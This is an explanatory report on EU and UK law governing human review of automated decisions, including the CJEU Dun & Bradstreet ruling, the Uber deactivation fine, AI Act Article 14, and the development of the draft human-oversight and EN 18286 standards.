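Applicants can hardly contest a refusal if they don't know the reason for it. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her information, including a score, that made her look like a very good credit risk. It added that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

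An Austrian court found in October 2019 that this was not enough, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already met its obligations. CK went back to court. The court's expert proposed that the agency give her the data it held on her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also proposed that it supply other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

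Under the CJEU's ruling, a firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is sufficient. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

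For instance, a lender could write, "We would have approved your application if you had lived at your current address for two years instead of five months." If somebody had mistyped an adult applicant's birth date, the applicant would read that approval required an age of at least 18 and would see the error at once. The GDPR also gives applicants a separate right to see their data. Together, these rights let the one person who certainly knows the correct birth date check it, although the applicant has to spend time doing so after the refusal.

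Somebody has to examine the model to judge whether five months at an address is a sensible reason to refuse a loan, because an explanation of this kind does not show that. If a firm claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in each case. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

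Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. But CK waited more than five years between her first court victory and the CJEU's ruling, and OQ waited five years between her complaint and the ruling in her case. Few people will pursue a 10-euro phone contract for that long, so most of those wrongly refused bear the loss themselves.

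### What makes a reviewer's involvement meaningful

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and firms cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) is a more detailed attempt to describe what a real reviewer needs.

The draft focuses mainly on what reviewers know and what they may do about it. They should consider all relevant data, including any facts the algorithm did not process. If they are not free to decide whether such facts matter, the decision may still count as solely automated. The authority therefore has organisations ask whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, whether they can get it, and whether they can disregard, complete or correct the algorithm's data.

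Its examples are mostly small mishaps. A misplaced comma makes an ordinary sum so large that an algorithm flags it as fraud. An address field is empty because the person's address is protected. An algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. A programmer could deal with each of these in advance, with a plausibility check on amounts, a code for protected addresses and a link to the leave calendar. The human reviewer's role is to handle mishaps that nobody has anticipated.

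Reviewers can also defer to the algorithm even when they have the right information. The draft describes an assessor who interviews a job applicant and finds no leadership qualities, but starts to doubt this because the algorithm gave the applicant a 9, and a number looks more solid than an impression. In another example, an intermediary that handles claims for insurers tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often, which may prevent meaningful intervention even if the assessors are well trained.

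The authority acknowledges that human reviewers have biases of their own, and that asking someone for more information can be a burden on them. It considers an algorithm better suited to some criteria, such as a minimum number of years of work experience. It also expects human intervention to be easier to organise with simple if-then rules than with machine learning, where the link between input and result is harder to explain.

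The 2026 checklist from the EDPS is written for EU institutions, but a bank could use much of it. As well as the workload limits and planted errors mentioned earlier, it includes arrangements that protect a reviewer who disagrees:

- the task description states explicitly that the reviewer may override the system
- reviewers can halt the whole system when they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal
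- more than one person independently checks decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights
- the organisation records how often reviewers agree with each other, and has a procedure for settling disagreements.

By these criteria, a clerk is not meaningfully involved if they see only a name, a score and a cut-off and must justify every exception to a manager, regardless of how often their decisions match the score. A clerk who can open the file, phone the applicant, correct a birth date and grant the loan probably is meaningfully involved, even if their decisions match the score in 98 cases out of 100.

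A bank can say at most that its human review is probably meaningful, because "meaningful" remains an open legal norm. The Dutch authority states that its draft is not a checklist, and the EDPS states that its checklist is not a formal compliance test. Neither document sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber 825 million euros under the law. According to Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, this would be the second-largest GDPR fine so far. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

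Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. The authority also found that the system sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that a human should have reviewed these decisions first.

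Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief, that drivers could dispute them, that it did not make them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, since it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions, other years and deactivations for other reasons. Engadget's *Uber hit with a nearly $1 billion fine for automatically deactivating drivers* reports that Uber has already appealed, so the findings may not stand.

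Part of the dispute is about whether a person reviewed the permanent deactivations. For temporary suspensions, the dispute is about timing, as Uber relies on later review while the authority wanted prior approval. Verdier's reason was that the drivers lost their income from one moment to the next. A driver who lives on daily fares may not be able to wait for a complaint to succeed.

The case for a human check before an account is closed is stronger for low ratings than for suspected fraud. A driver's average rating usually falls gradually, so Uber would lose little by sending a warning and having somebody read the complaints first. An exact numeric limit applies equally to every driver, but it does not separate dangerous drivers from those whom a few customers want to punish. In a similar case in the Dutch authority's draft, a delivery firm's assessor checks whether a complaint is specific,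 because a vague one may be an attempt to harass the delivery person.

Waiting for a reviewer could let suspected fraud continue. An automatic suspension is easier to defend in these cases if it has a short time limit, after which the account reopens unless a person has confirmed the suspicion. Software can measure a detour precisely, but a driver avoiding an accident may follow the same route as one inflating the fare. The time limit would apply even if the driver didn't complain, and Uber rather than the driver would bear the consequences of a slow review.

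The fine does not compensate anyone for lost fares. The Swiss digital-rights group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters that it is preparing a class action to claim compensation for them.

### Where the law is moving

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Rijo explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed firms to make significant automated decisions since 5 February 2026, provided that they put safeguards in place. The main exception is for sensitive data. To refuse loans automatically, a British lender no longer has to show that a contract requires it, that a law authorises it or that the applicant has agreed.

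This removes the general rule in favour of a reviewer without putting a technical standard in its place. A replacement standard would have to specify how to measure wrongful refusals, how many are tolerable and what happens when there are more. Wrongful refusals are hard to measure in lending because a bank finds out when a borrower does not repay, but never learns whether a person it refused would have repaid. It could test this by lending to a random sample of the people its model rejects. If it lent 5,000 euros each to 100 of them and 30 repaid nothing, the test would cost up to 150,000 euros. The 70 who repaid would not prove 70 errors, since a lender may reasonably refuse applicants with a 30 per cent risk of default, so someone would still have to decide what risk justifies a refusal.

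California has instead made rules on automated decision-making technology through its privacy regulator. The rules received final approval in September 2025, but the duties apply only from 1 January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how they work in practice.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a critical analysis, describes the change as a move away from the general ban. The change was meant partly to settle what "necessary" means in the contract exception. A strict reader could argue that an automated refusal is never necessary if a clerk could have decided the application. Under the proposal, a firm could use the exception even where a person could have made the decision. This would give businesses certainty, but it would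 also make it easier to drop prior human approval without requiring any test of the system that replaces it.

The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, seem unwilling to accept the changes to Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, found that the Council's first compromise text appeared to have dropped them. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* gives an overview of the Council's GDPR amendments and mentions none to Article 22. The overview may be incomplete, but it would be surprising if it left out a change to the ban on automated decisions.

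If the Council prevails, EU lenders will keep the present rule, which has exceptions and does not define a "meaningful" reviewer. The Commission's version could still return in the negotiations. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, the negotiations start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

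## The EU AI Act and its draft standard on human oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems that make or prepare the kind of individual decisions about people that Article 22 of the GDPR covers. It requires developers to make human oversight possible before a high-risk system reaches its users. High-risk uses include credit scoring, hiring, education and public administration. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

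European standards bodies are writing a technical standard for human oversight. Such a standard could let firms do without a human overseer, or it could specify what the overseer must be able to do. The August 2026 draft mostly specifies the overseer's work, although one clause covers systems in which nobody can intervene in time.

### What Article 14 requires of providers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The amount of oversight must fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Providers can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both.

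The provider must deliver the system in a form that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

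The list covers what overseers can do, not how many errors they catch, so a lending system could offer everything on it and still send out every refusal before anyone saw it.

Article 14 requires prior approval for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate, even though these are some of the settings in which a false match does the most harm.

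### What deployers must do

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrotechnical association VDE, lists further duties: following the provider's instructions, carrying out the oversight measures, ensuring that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspending the system if risks or malfunctions arise.

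The duty to suspend is a vague return trigger because it depends on the deployer recognising the malfunction. The duty on input data may not help a loan applicant whose birth date somebody mistyped, since age is relevant to a loan even when the recorded age is wrong.

A bank that buys a scoring system is only a deployer, while one that develops and uses its own is also the provider. This matters for automation bias because Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the bias arises at the deployer, where workload, tiredness, training and the working environment all affect it. A provider can redesign the software's interface but has no control over its customer's staffing. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read the two articles together as also requiring deployers to raise awareness of the bias, as far as they control its causes.

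They also see a considerable risk that providers will reduce the duty to a simple notice to the overseer. The warning in the Commission's experiment with bankers and recruiters made no visible difference, which suggests that such a notice would achieve little.

Providers may also encourage too much doubt. A screen that casts doubt on every output protects the provider against the charge of encouraging blind trust, but it may lead overseers to overturn more correct decisions. If a system gets 200 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and the doubts lead overseers to overturn 2 per cent of the correct decisions instead of 1 per cent, they introduce another 98 errors. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the deployer and the people affected would bear the consequences.

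Complying with the AI Act does not settle how the GDPR applies. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even when trained overseers know about automation bias, because the CJEU looked at how much the score determined the outcome. They also think that SCHUFA's scoring system probably falls outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system. If so, it would be subject to the GDPR's rules on human intervention but not to Article 14 of the AI Act.

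### Adding a person does not change the class

Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a firm cannot avoid these duties by putting an employee between the system and the customer. As Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises them, human involvement cannot change a system's purpose or the area in which a firm uses it, so it does not affect whether the system is high-risk. The draft also treats linked systems as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, so a lender could not avoid the duties by splitting its scoring into several programs that each look harmless.

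The Act does have an exemption that takes account of human work. According to ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, a system used in a listed area can fall outside the high-risk class if it:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of a completed human activity
- detects patterns or deviations in decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment
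- does preparatory work for an assessment.

Systems that profile people remain high-risk even where the exemption would otherwise apply, which matters for credit decisions. But a school could use software that compares a teacher's finished grades with earlier ones and flags unusual results. A teacher who lowers a grade because of a flag has let the system influence the assessment, whatever its maker intended. Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in protection because providers judge for themselves whether the exemption applies, and no authority checks beforehand. Under the amended rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, providers must still document that judgement before they sell the system, and they must register the system.

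### The new dates

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the proposal to change Article 22 of the GDPR, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring software. For AI embedded in products, they now start on 2 August 2028, the trade federation Leaseurope reports. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the delays as sixteen and twelve months. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

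For some products, the oversight rules may eventually come from product law rather than Article 14 of the AI Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a new provision that allows limits on Article 14 and neighbouring duties where product law, such as the rules on medical devices, already protects people equally well or better. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies, and the overall level of protection must not fall.

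### How a standard acquires legal force

The word "effectively" in Article 14 is an open legal norm, and a harmonised standard can give providers the more specific requirements they would like. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, though someone can still show that its system breaches the law. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) describes the same effect for connected toys under another EU law, and notes that draft standards do not have it yet.

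If a supplier of lending software follows a cited oversight standard in full, but loan officers using the software catch hardly any errors, the authority would start by presuming that the supplier had met the duties the standard covers, and would need evidence to conclude otherwise. Without a standard, the supplier would have to justify its design itself. The bank using the software would still have its own duties under Article 26.

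Following the standard is voluntary, so a supplier can choose another design and justify it. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more transparency in how AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What the draft standard covers

The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3, where "prEN" marks a European standard that is not yet final. In February 2026 VDE still described a single planned document on logging, transparency and human oversight, but by August human oversight had its own part. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as primarily for organisations, in any sector, that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

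DIN, the German standards body, published the English draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The full text costs at least 105.20 euros. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is free and shows the subject of each clause, but not its requirements.

| Clause | Subject | Closest provision of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Risk scenarios, reaction time, choice of measures, technical infeasibility of real-time intervention, overload | Article 14(2) and (3) |
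| 5.3 | Retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention, continuous monitoring | Article 14(3) and (4)(a) |
| 5.4 | Measures carried out by the deployer | Article 14(3)(b) |
| 5.5 | Awareness of automation bias and testing for it | Article 14(4)(b) |
| 5.6 | Help with interpreting outputs, training material | Article 14(4)(c) |
| 5.7 | Disregard, override, reverse, transition to a safe state | Article 14(4)(d) and (e) |
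| 5.8 | Remote biometric identification | Article 14(5) |
| 6 | Instructions for use, technical documentation | Articles 13 and 11 |

The right-hand column matches the headings to the Act by subject. The draft's own table of correspondence, in an annex, will matter legally because the presumption of conformity extends only to the duties that a cited standard covers.

### Reaction time and infeasible intervention

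Clause 5.2 places oversight within risk management and includes a heading on the "reaction timeframe". An overseer has to notice a fault, understand it and act before the harm occurs. If a fault makes a lending system refuse all of the 1,000 applications it handles an hour, and the supervisor needs 15 minutes to notice and 5 minutes to stop the system, about 333 applicants are refused. The bank can withdraw those refusals the next day, but twenty minutes could be far too long for an insulin pump that delivers the wrong dose.

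The same clause has a heading on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". This is the most important heading in the draft for deciding where standards can replace human intervention, because it concerns cases where a person cannot do the job at all. Baum and Laux's example of a car that brakes in an emergency is one such case.

The final wording will determine how far a firm can rely on this clause. A strict rule would require the provider to prove, with published tests, that a hard limit or another built-in control keeps the risk acceptable, while a lax rule would accept a written explanation that people are too slow. Whether human intervention is feasible also depends partly on how the service is designed. For example, a lender that promises an answer in two seconds makes prior human approval impossible, although lending does not require that speed.

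The draft standard also has a heading on overload. If a system raises alerts on 5 per cent of 10,000 daily decisions, overseers receive 500 alerts a day. At three minutes each, two overseers could handle 320 and would leave 180 unread. Adding alerts to catch more errors would leave more unread unless the bank also adds staff.

### Three kinds of measure and no general prior approval

Clause 5.3 of the draft standard divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Retrospective review corresponds to later review, and continuous monitoring to live monitoring. Alert-triggered intervention relies on a return trigger.

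Alerts catch the faults that their designers thought of and could measure. They do little for an adult whose file wrongly gives their age as 15, because the system is applying a clear rule to a clear number and nothing triggers an alert.

Retrospective review can find that error only if the reviewer opens that file. If 200 of 10,000 decisions are wrong and the bank samples 100 of them, it can expect to find two errors, and there is a 13 per cent chance that it finds none. A sample of that size can give a rough idea of the error rate, but about 198 applicants would still depend on complaints to have their decisions corrected.

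The draft standard's contents list has no general category for prior approval. Only clause 5.8, on remote biometric identification, has a heading about blocking outputs until someone has reviewed them. The clause follows the Act's two-person rule and also covers the reviewers' independence, which affects how many false matches they confirm. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 1 per cent, but if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, both will confirm 10 per cent.

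The draft standard has no general category for prior approval, but it does not prohibit it. A bank can still use a scoring system for advice and have an officer make each decision, and Article 22 of the GDPR may require this. The overseer's ability to disregard an output also makes most sense where a person decides. But the standard's three main types of measure can all operate after outputs have begun to take effect.

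Spain's AI supervisory agency takes a firmer view in its non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025), which it developed with companies in a pilot programme. The guide usually recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses, even when there are many actions. It does not particularly recommend intervening afterwards, because the damage to someone's rights may be hard to reverse. In its example of a system that proposes social aid, a public official validates the amount for each family. A provider following the guide could therefore arrange oversight differently from one that only chose among the draft standard's three categories.

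### Disregard, override, reverse and stop

Clause 5.7 gives separate headings to four functions, including disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. A loan officer disregards a score by ignoring it and assessing the applicant independently, overrides a refusal by changing it to "grant", and reverses a refusal by withdrawing it after it has gone out. Providers have to treat these functions separately because they need different software. Disregarding an output may only require that the officer is free to ignore it, while reversing one requires finding every system that acted on it. A bank that has already reported a refusal to a credit agency cannot reverse it just by changing its own record.

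The safe state is harder to define for a digital service than for a machine that can stop moving. A bank that halts its lending system could refuse everyone, approve everyone or keep the applications for human staff. Keeping them looks safest but would occupy 63 people if the bank received 10,000 applications a day and each took three minutes. Without those people, stopping the system would replace wrongful refusals with long delays, and an overseer who knows this may hesitate to press the stop button.

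Clause 5.4 covers the measures that providers leave to deployers, including conditions for those measures and limits on residual risk, the risk that remains after other protections. Without such limits, a provider could hand every difficult case to the deployer's staff and call that oversight.

### The international counterpart

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is about to publish ISO/IEC 42105, a document on the same subject. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* lists it as in its final production steps. The document guides organisations of every type on human control and monitoring throughout a system's life cycle, and builds on an earlier specification about the controllability of automated AI systems.

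ISO/IEC 42105 has a wider audience than the European draft, so a hospital or bank that only uses AI may find it more directly relevant. But it is guidance, which gives an auditor less to test than requirements would. It also brings no presumption of conformity by itself. Under the AI Act, that presumption comes from following a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal or common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission adopts. A firm could follow the international guidance carefully and still have to show a European regulator, point by point, that its oversight works.

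### Testing whether the oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes ways for an auditor to check compliance, ranging from checklists to experiments. A checklist might include whether the overseer has been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers measured whether they noticed faulty outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode those outputs correctly.

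Checklists are cheap and easy to repeat, but a firm can tick every box without preventing any harm. At Cigna, qualified doctors with the authority to decide issued the denials, so its process might have passed a checklist that did not cover the time spent per case. A longer list would help. It could specify the overseer's skills and the length of a shift, for example, but Langer and colleagues point out that there is no natural limit to the possible items.

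Experiments provide evidence that the oversight works, but they are much more demanding. They require staff who know how to run studies with people, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. Langer and colleagues add that nobody has settled how often to repeat the experiments, for instance whether to do so after every software update or change of personnel.

Suppose a provider wants to test whether a new screen raises the share of errors that overseers catch from 30 to 40 per cent. Under the usual statistical conventions (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference), it needs roughly 356 planted errors for each of the old and new screens, or 712 in total. If one case in ten contains an error, the overseers must review 7,120 cases. At three minutes each, that takes 356 hours, or about 45 working days, for one comparison in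 one setting. The real number would be higher because the same overseer tends to repeat the same kind of mistake.

AESIA's guide offers an alternative that needs fewer resources, called a "forced error" mode. The provider builds a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to test and train overseers. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the error and enter the right dose. The function works only in test environments, since a planted error in live use could cause harm. This restriction is sensible for insulin, but a doctor who suspects a test will probably look more closely than usual, so the measured catch rate may be too high.

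The draft European standard has a heading on testing for automation bias, which goes further than Article 14's reference to awareness. The effect of such testing depends on who runs it and what happens when overseers fail. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing every oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but expect legislators and standards bodies to be reluctant to require it everywhere. They propose that standards at least refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that firms have to keep up with new findings, including those about other biases.

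Even a well-funded test of oversight needs an agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats selection as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which counts as unfair. Inviting one more woman would raise the figure to 100 per cent. An overseer who leaves the list unchanged may have overlooked discrimination, or may have sensibly given little weight to a difference of one person, and the test cannot score that decision until somebody decides which.

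Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the answers are unclear. This would miss a firm whose checklist answers are clear but whose overseers are ineffective. Records from live use would be a better basis for deciding when to run an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier note that experts could check decision time stamps for signs of inattention, and an average of 1.2 seconds per case would justify a closer look however complete the checklist was. They also expect expert testimony to be the main way to prove automation bias in court, since one bad decision rarely proves it and re-enacting the process is expensive.

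### Replacing the person or describing the job

Most of the draft's headings assume a human overseer and cover who that person is, what training material they receive, what alerts reach them and which controls they can use. A cited version would mainly replace the argument between a provider and a regulator about what "effectively" means. This would save firms money and reduce their uncertainty, and it could improve oversight if the standard required proof that overseers catch errors. If it required only training material and controls, it would legally protect the kinds of arrangements that performed poorly in the experiments.

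When alerts determine which cases anyone sees, a rule takes over part of the overseer's work. The overseer still decides the flagged cases, but whoever set the threshold has already decided all the others. The clause on infeasible intervention could go further and allow a technical control instead of a person. To be an adequate substitute, that control would need a measurable limit, a test that outsiders could repeat and a condition for taking the system out of service.

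Providers that breach Article 14 risk a substantial fine, but the money does not go to the people harmed, such as an applicant who lost a loan or a patient who received the wrong dose. They would have to seek compensation under other laws, possibly from a company that can show it followed the standard.

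## Who writes, publishes and checks the standards

The draft standard on human oversight still has to go through a process that another AI standard, EN 18286, completed in October 2026. EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning the procedures companies use to design, test, document and correct the AI systems they develop. It was the first standard to gain legal force under the AI Act, so its history is the best available guide to how the others will gain it.

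Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The newsletter writer adamleonsmith points out in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance with the Act, which surprises people new to regulatory quality systems. A supplier of lending software, for example, needs written procedures for handling data, for testing the system before, during and after development, for monitoring it once banks use it, and for reporting serious incidents. It must also set out which managers and employees are responsible for what. Article 17 sets no maximum error rate, so a supplier could meet these requirements and still sell a model that wrongly refuses 2 per cent of applicants.

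### From the request to a failed vote

The process starts when the European Commission sends a standardisation request. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards organisations, such as DIN in Germany. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, before the AI Act became law, and replaced it with a second decision in 2025.

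The committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI. In a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, the European Commission said it had found basic differences in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which companies usually apply to their own objectives, while the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, the ISO definition draws attention to the lost customer, and the Act's definition to the person without a loan. According to adamleonsmith, the European standard also could not let providers pick controls from a list as they saw fit, as the international one does.

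A working group of JTC 21 wrote the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), and CEN and CENELEC held a public enquiry on it from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. During an enquiry, anyone can comment through a national standards body, and those bodies vote. The draft failed. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates, reports that it missed both voting criteria, because too few national members supported it and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The committee also received 1,288 comments, roughly 23 for each of the draft's 55 or so pages.

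### From the failed vote to the Official Journal

The project editor proposed a response to the comments, and participants who disagreed could ask for reconsideration. The working group scheduled a meeting in London from 2 to 6 March to examine those requests. Five eight-hour days would have allowed less than two minutes for each of the 1,288 comments, so the editor's proposals probably settled most of them.

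The national members then approved the standard in another vote, which closed on 11 June, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication at the end of July.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up their late AI standards. They can now publish a standard directly after a successful enquiry, without the usual formal vote, and a small group of experts can finish the most delayed drafts. Skipping the vote saves time where members broadly agree, but a national body that votes in favour while asking for changes never votes on the changed text. CEN and CENELEC could publish the human oversight standard this way if the draft passes its enquiry.

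The Commission had to assess EN 18286 before citing it. It uses its own staff to assess AI standards, whereas in other fields it has often relied on outside consultants. Seven officials take part in JTC 21 as observers, without drafting or voting. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the committee's drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

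The Commission cited EN 18286 through an implementing decision. The standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the presumption of conformity relates to Article 17. A supplier that follows EN 18286 therefore still has to show separately that people can oversee its system. Suppliers of lending software have until December 2027 to prepare.

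Outsiders cannot easily tell which of the 1,288 comments changed the text. CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents within the organisations that take part, so a consumer group would have to get the draft and the final standard and compare them.

The Commission's assessment criteria are easier to find, and they affect how much a standard on human oversight could achieve. The Commission uses a checklist under which a standard should:

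- leave no room for arbitrary choices
- contain reproducible tests that can show compliance objectively
- avoid interpreting the legal requirements
- place requirements on the product's design and properties, rather than on a company's competence or resources.

The last criterion fits quality management badly, because Article 17 is itself about how a company organises its work. For human oversight, it would favour clauses about screens and stop buttons over clauses about how many trained people a bank employs. The experiments on reviewers suggest that the staffing clauses matter at least as much. The ban on interpretation is also a problem, because providers most need to know what "effectively" means in Article 14. A drafter can specify a test instead of defining the word, but choosing the pass mark still means judging what the law requires.

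### Who sits on the committee

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. It wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and ensure that consultants disclose the clients they represent.

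The Commission replied, citing a questionnaire from spring 2025, that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. ETUC reports that 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered, and cautions that the sample may not be representative. If 74 of the 146 belonged to those groups and all 49 non-respondents worked for companies, the groups would make up only 38 per cent of the committee. The complainant asked for disclosure because "independents" may also include consultants with corporate clients.

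The number of participants is a poor guide to influence. The Commission describes one of the four bodies that represent wider interests, the environmental coalition ECOS, as mostly following the work without joining the technical discussions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. ANEC, the consumers' body, has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits it with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU funds part of this participation, giving ANEC an average of 1.37 million euros a year and ETUC 366,000, but these sums cover all their standards work, not just AI. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process still make it hard for such bodies to contribute.

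The Commission also defends industry's presence, arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. The complainant wanted rules similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude the companies that develop AI systems from JTC 21.

This is a good argument against excluding companies, but not against telling the public which experts work for them, since a register of affiliations would exclude nobody. The committee's platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct does not allow participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent. The Commission's remaining objection is that someone would first have to assess how disclosure would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

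The national votes are a partial safeguard, because the experts who write a draft cannot adopt it themselves. The failed enquiry on EN 18286 shows that national bodies do vote drafts down. However, a large company can also take part in the national bodies that prepare those votes.

### Who can read the text

CEN and CENELEC hold the copyright in their standards, and national bodies sell them. DIN, for example, sells the draft on human oversight. The Greek standards body showed the contents list and foreword of the EN 18286 draft online, but a reader of adamleonsmith's newsletter had to ask where people outside the CEN process could find the text.

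In March 2024, the CJEU changed the rules on public access to finished standards in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*. Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety, and the Commission had refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest therefore justified disclosing them.

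The Commission reads the judgment narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions stay confidential. On this reading, anyone has been able to ask the Commission for a free copy of EN 18286 since October 2026, but by then the text was final. A group representing borrowers may have to pay or search for a draft while it can still influence the wording.

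In reply, CEN and CENELEC point to the public enquiry, which is open to all interested parties. They also mention the committee's website and its newsletter, which has about 500 subscribers. The website and newsletter helpfully tell people that a draft exists and roughly what it covers, but people need to read the text of a clause to comment on it usefully.

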